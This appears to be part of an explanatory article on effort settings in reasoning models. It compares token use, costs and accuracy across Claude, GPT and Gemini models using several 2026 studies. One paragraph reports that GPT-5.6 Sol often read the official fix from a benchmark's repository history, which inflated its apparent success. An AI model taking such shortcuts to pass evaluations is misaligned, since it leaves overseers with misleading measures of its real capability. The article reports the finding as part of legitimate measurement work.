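Anthropic's Claude models also have an effort setting. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the default is high on most Claude models and medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. At low effort, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks. At max, its reasoning has no length constraint. At every level, the model decides for each request whether to reason at all.

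An effort level is different from a token budget. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Amazon's documentation for Claude on its cloud service, calls the level "soft guidance". It affects how readily and how much the model reasons, but the model still determines where to stop. It may stop too early at a low setting or too late at a high one.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed how it trains its models to follow these levels. L1, a published method that puts a length limit in the prompt, trains one model to work at many lengths. A developer could train effort levels similarly by naming the level in the prompt and applying a different per-token penalty for each. Such training can leave some redundant reasoning. When Wang and colleagues added ROM to a Qwen model trained with L1, the model used 21.6% fewer tokens on 40 MATH-500 problems, with the same accuracy.

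### What higher effort buys

According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company's models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at any effort level. A high setting could still waste tokens on those tasks. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied the effort level of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and three from the GPT-5.6 family. They measured waste on tasks that a model solved at every level, where the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

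Most increases were smaller. On the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. Longer reasoning was only part of the reason. The model works on these tasks in a series of calls, each of which processes the history of the earlier ones, and the number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Turning reasoning off sometimes raised the cost. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, and made 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

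Models usually solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some tasks they had solved at a lower level. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. This is weak evidence that extra reasoning did harm, because each task ran once per level, and a follow-up with four runs found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them.

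At higher effort, models also checked their results more, both on tasks they solved and on tasks they failed. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, a task's repository history can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of more reasoning therefore came from finding the official fix.

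Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest level and moving up only when a check shows that the answer is wrong. This matched or beat the highest level on every model and benchmark, at lower cost for most of the proprietary models. Suppose low effort costs $0.27 per task and xhigh costs $1.24, and a user tries low first. If low effort succeeds on a share $p$ of tasks, the average cost is

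$$0.27 + (1-p) \times 1.24$$

which is less than $1.24 whenever $p$ is above about 22%. The method needs a reliable check, such as a set of software tests. It also gives the model several attempts, which accounts for some of its success.

### When the cheaper model costs more

Companies charge for reasoning tokens at the same rate as other output, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models and counted how often the one with the lower listed price cost more. This happened in 21.8% of comparisons in the March 2026 version, which covered eight models and nine tasks. The share rose to 32% in the May revision, which used twelve tasks, including some for AI agents. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more to run on the full set of tasks.

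For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved one AIME problem in the March version, with written solutions of about equal length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. Including the solutions, GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens at $14 per million, or about 1.4 cents, while Gemini wrote 12,335 at $3 per million, or about 3.7 cents. When the researchers excluded reasoning tokens from the cost, the average number of reversals per task, out of 28 pairs, fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

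In the most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, but this comparison is less informative because Haiku ran with its reasoning turned off. Among models with reasoning turned on, the largest reversal in the March version was about ninefold. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $367 on the factual questions of SimpleQA and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $41, although Opus's listed price was more than twice as high. Effort settings also differed between models, with GPT-5.2 set to high and GPT-5 Mini to medium.

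Chen, Zhang and colleagues also ran three models six times on each AIME problem. The largest difference was on a problem where GPT-5 Mini used 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens in its longest run as in its shortest. The ratio averaged 2.6 across models and problems, and never exceeded about 2 on any problem for Gemini 3 Flash. A user therefore can't predict the cost of one answer precisely, even if they have asked the same question before.

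In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) tested somewhat newer models on the 30 AIME 2026 problems. Sonnet 5 attempted each problem five times per setting, and the others attempted each once.

| Model and effort | Right answers | Average cost per attempt | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, default (medium) | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, default (high) | 137 of 150 | $0.070 | $0.53 |
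| Claude Sonnet 5, high requested | 139 of 150 | $0.080 | $0.59 |
| Claude Fable 5, default (high) | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $1.99 |

The two Sonnet rows use the same effort level, according to Anthropic's documentation, but the second cost about 15% more. Moon's 95% interval for the difference is $0.002 to $0.020 per attempt. The explicit request went first in every pair, so the order may have contributed to the difference. Fable 5 was the only model to solve every problem, and Moon found that users can't turn its reasoning off. With only 30 problems, the differences in accuracy are uncertain.

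### What token bills can show about waste

High token use doesn't prove that a model's reasoning was redundant. When GPT-5.2 solves a problem with 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash uses 11,749, we know that a short solution exists, but not that Gemini could have found it sooner. Repeated runs of one model are better evidence, because they show what that model can do with fewer tokens. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues analyze cost separately from accuracy, so some of the short runs may have ended in wrong answers. Sun and colleagues' comparison comes closest to measuring waste, since it holds the model and the task fixed and includes only tasks solved at every effort level, though nobody could have identified those tasks in advance.

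Low token use can also mislead. In Moon's preliminary tests, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly with about 10 output tokens each, too few for any reasoning. On the problems in the same positions in AIME 2026, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. The model had probably memorized the 2025 answers.

To find out which tokens were redundant, users would have to cut the trace at successive points and force an answer at each, as Guan and colleagues did with open models. Users of these closed models see a count of reasoning tokens but not the full trace, so they can't distinguish repetition from a search that the model needed. They also can't tell whether a commercial model's long response results from training on final answers alone or from a high default effort level, which the developer might have chosen because customers cared more about accuracy than cost.
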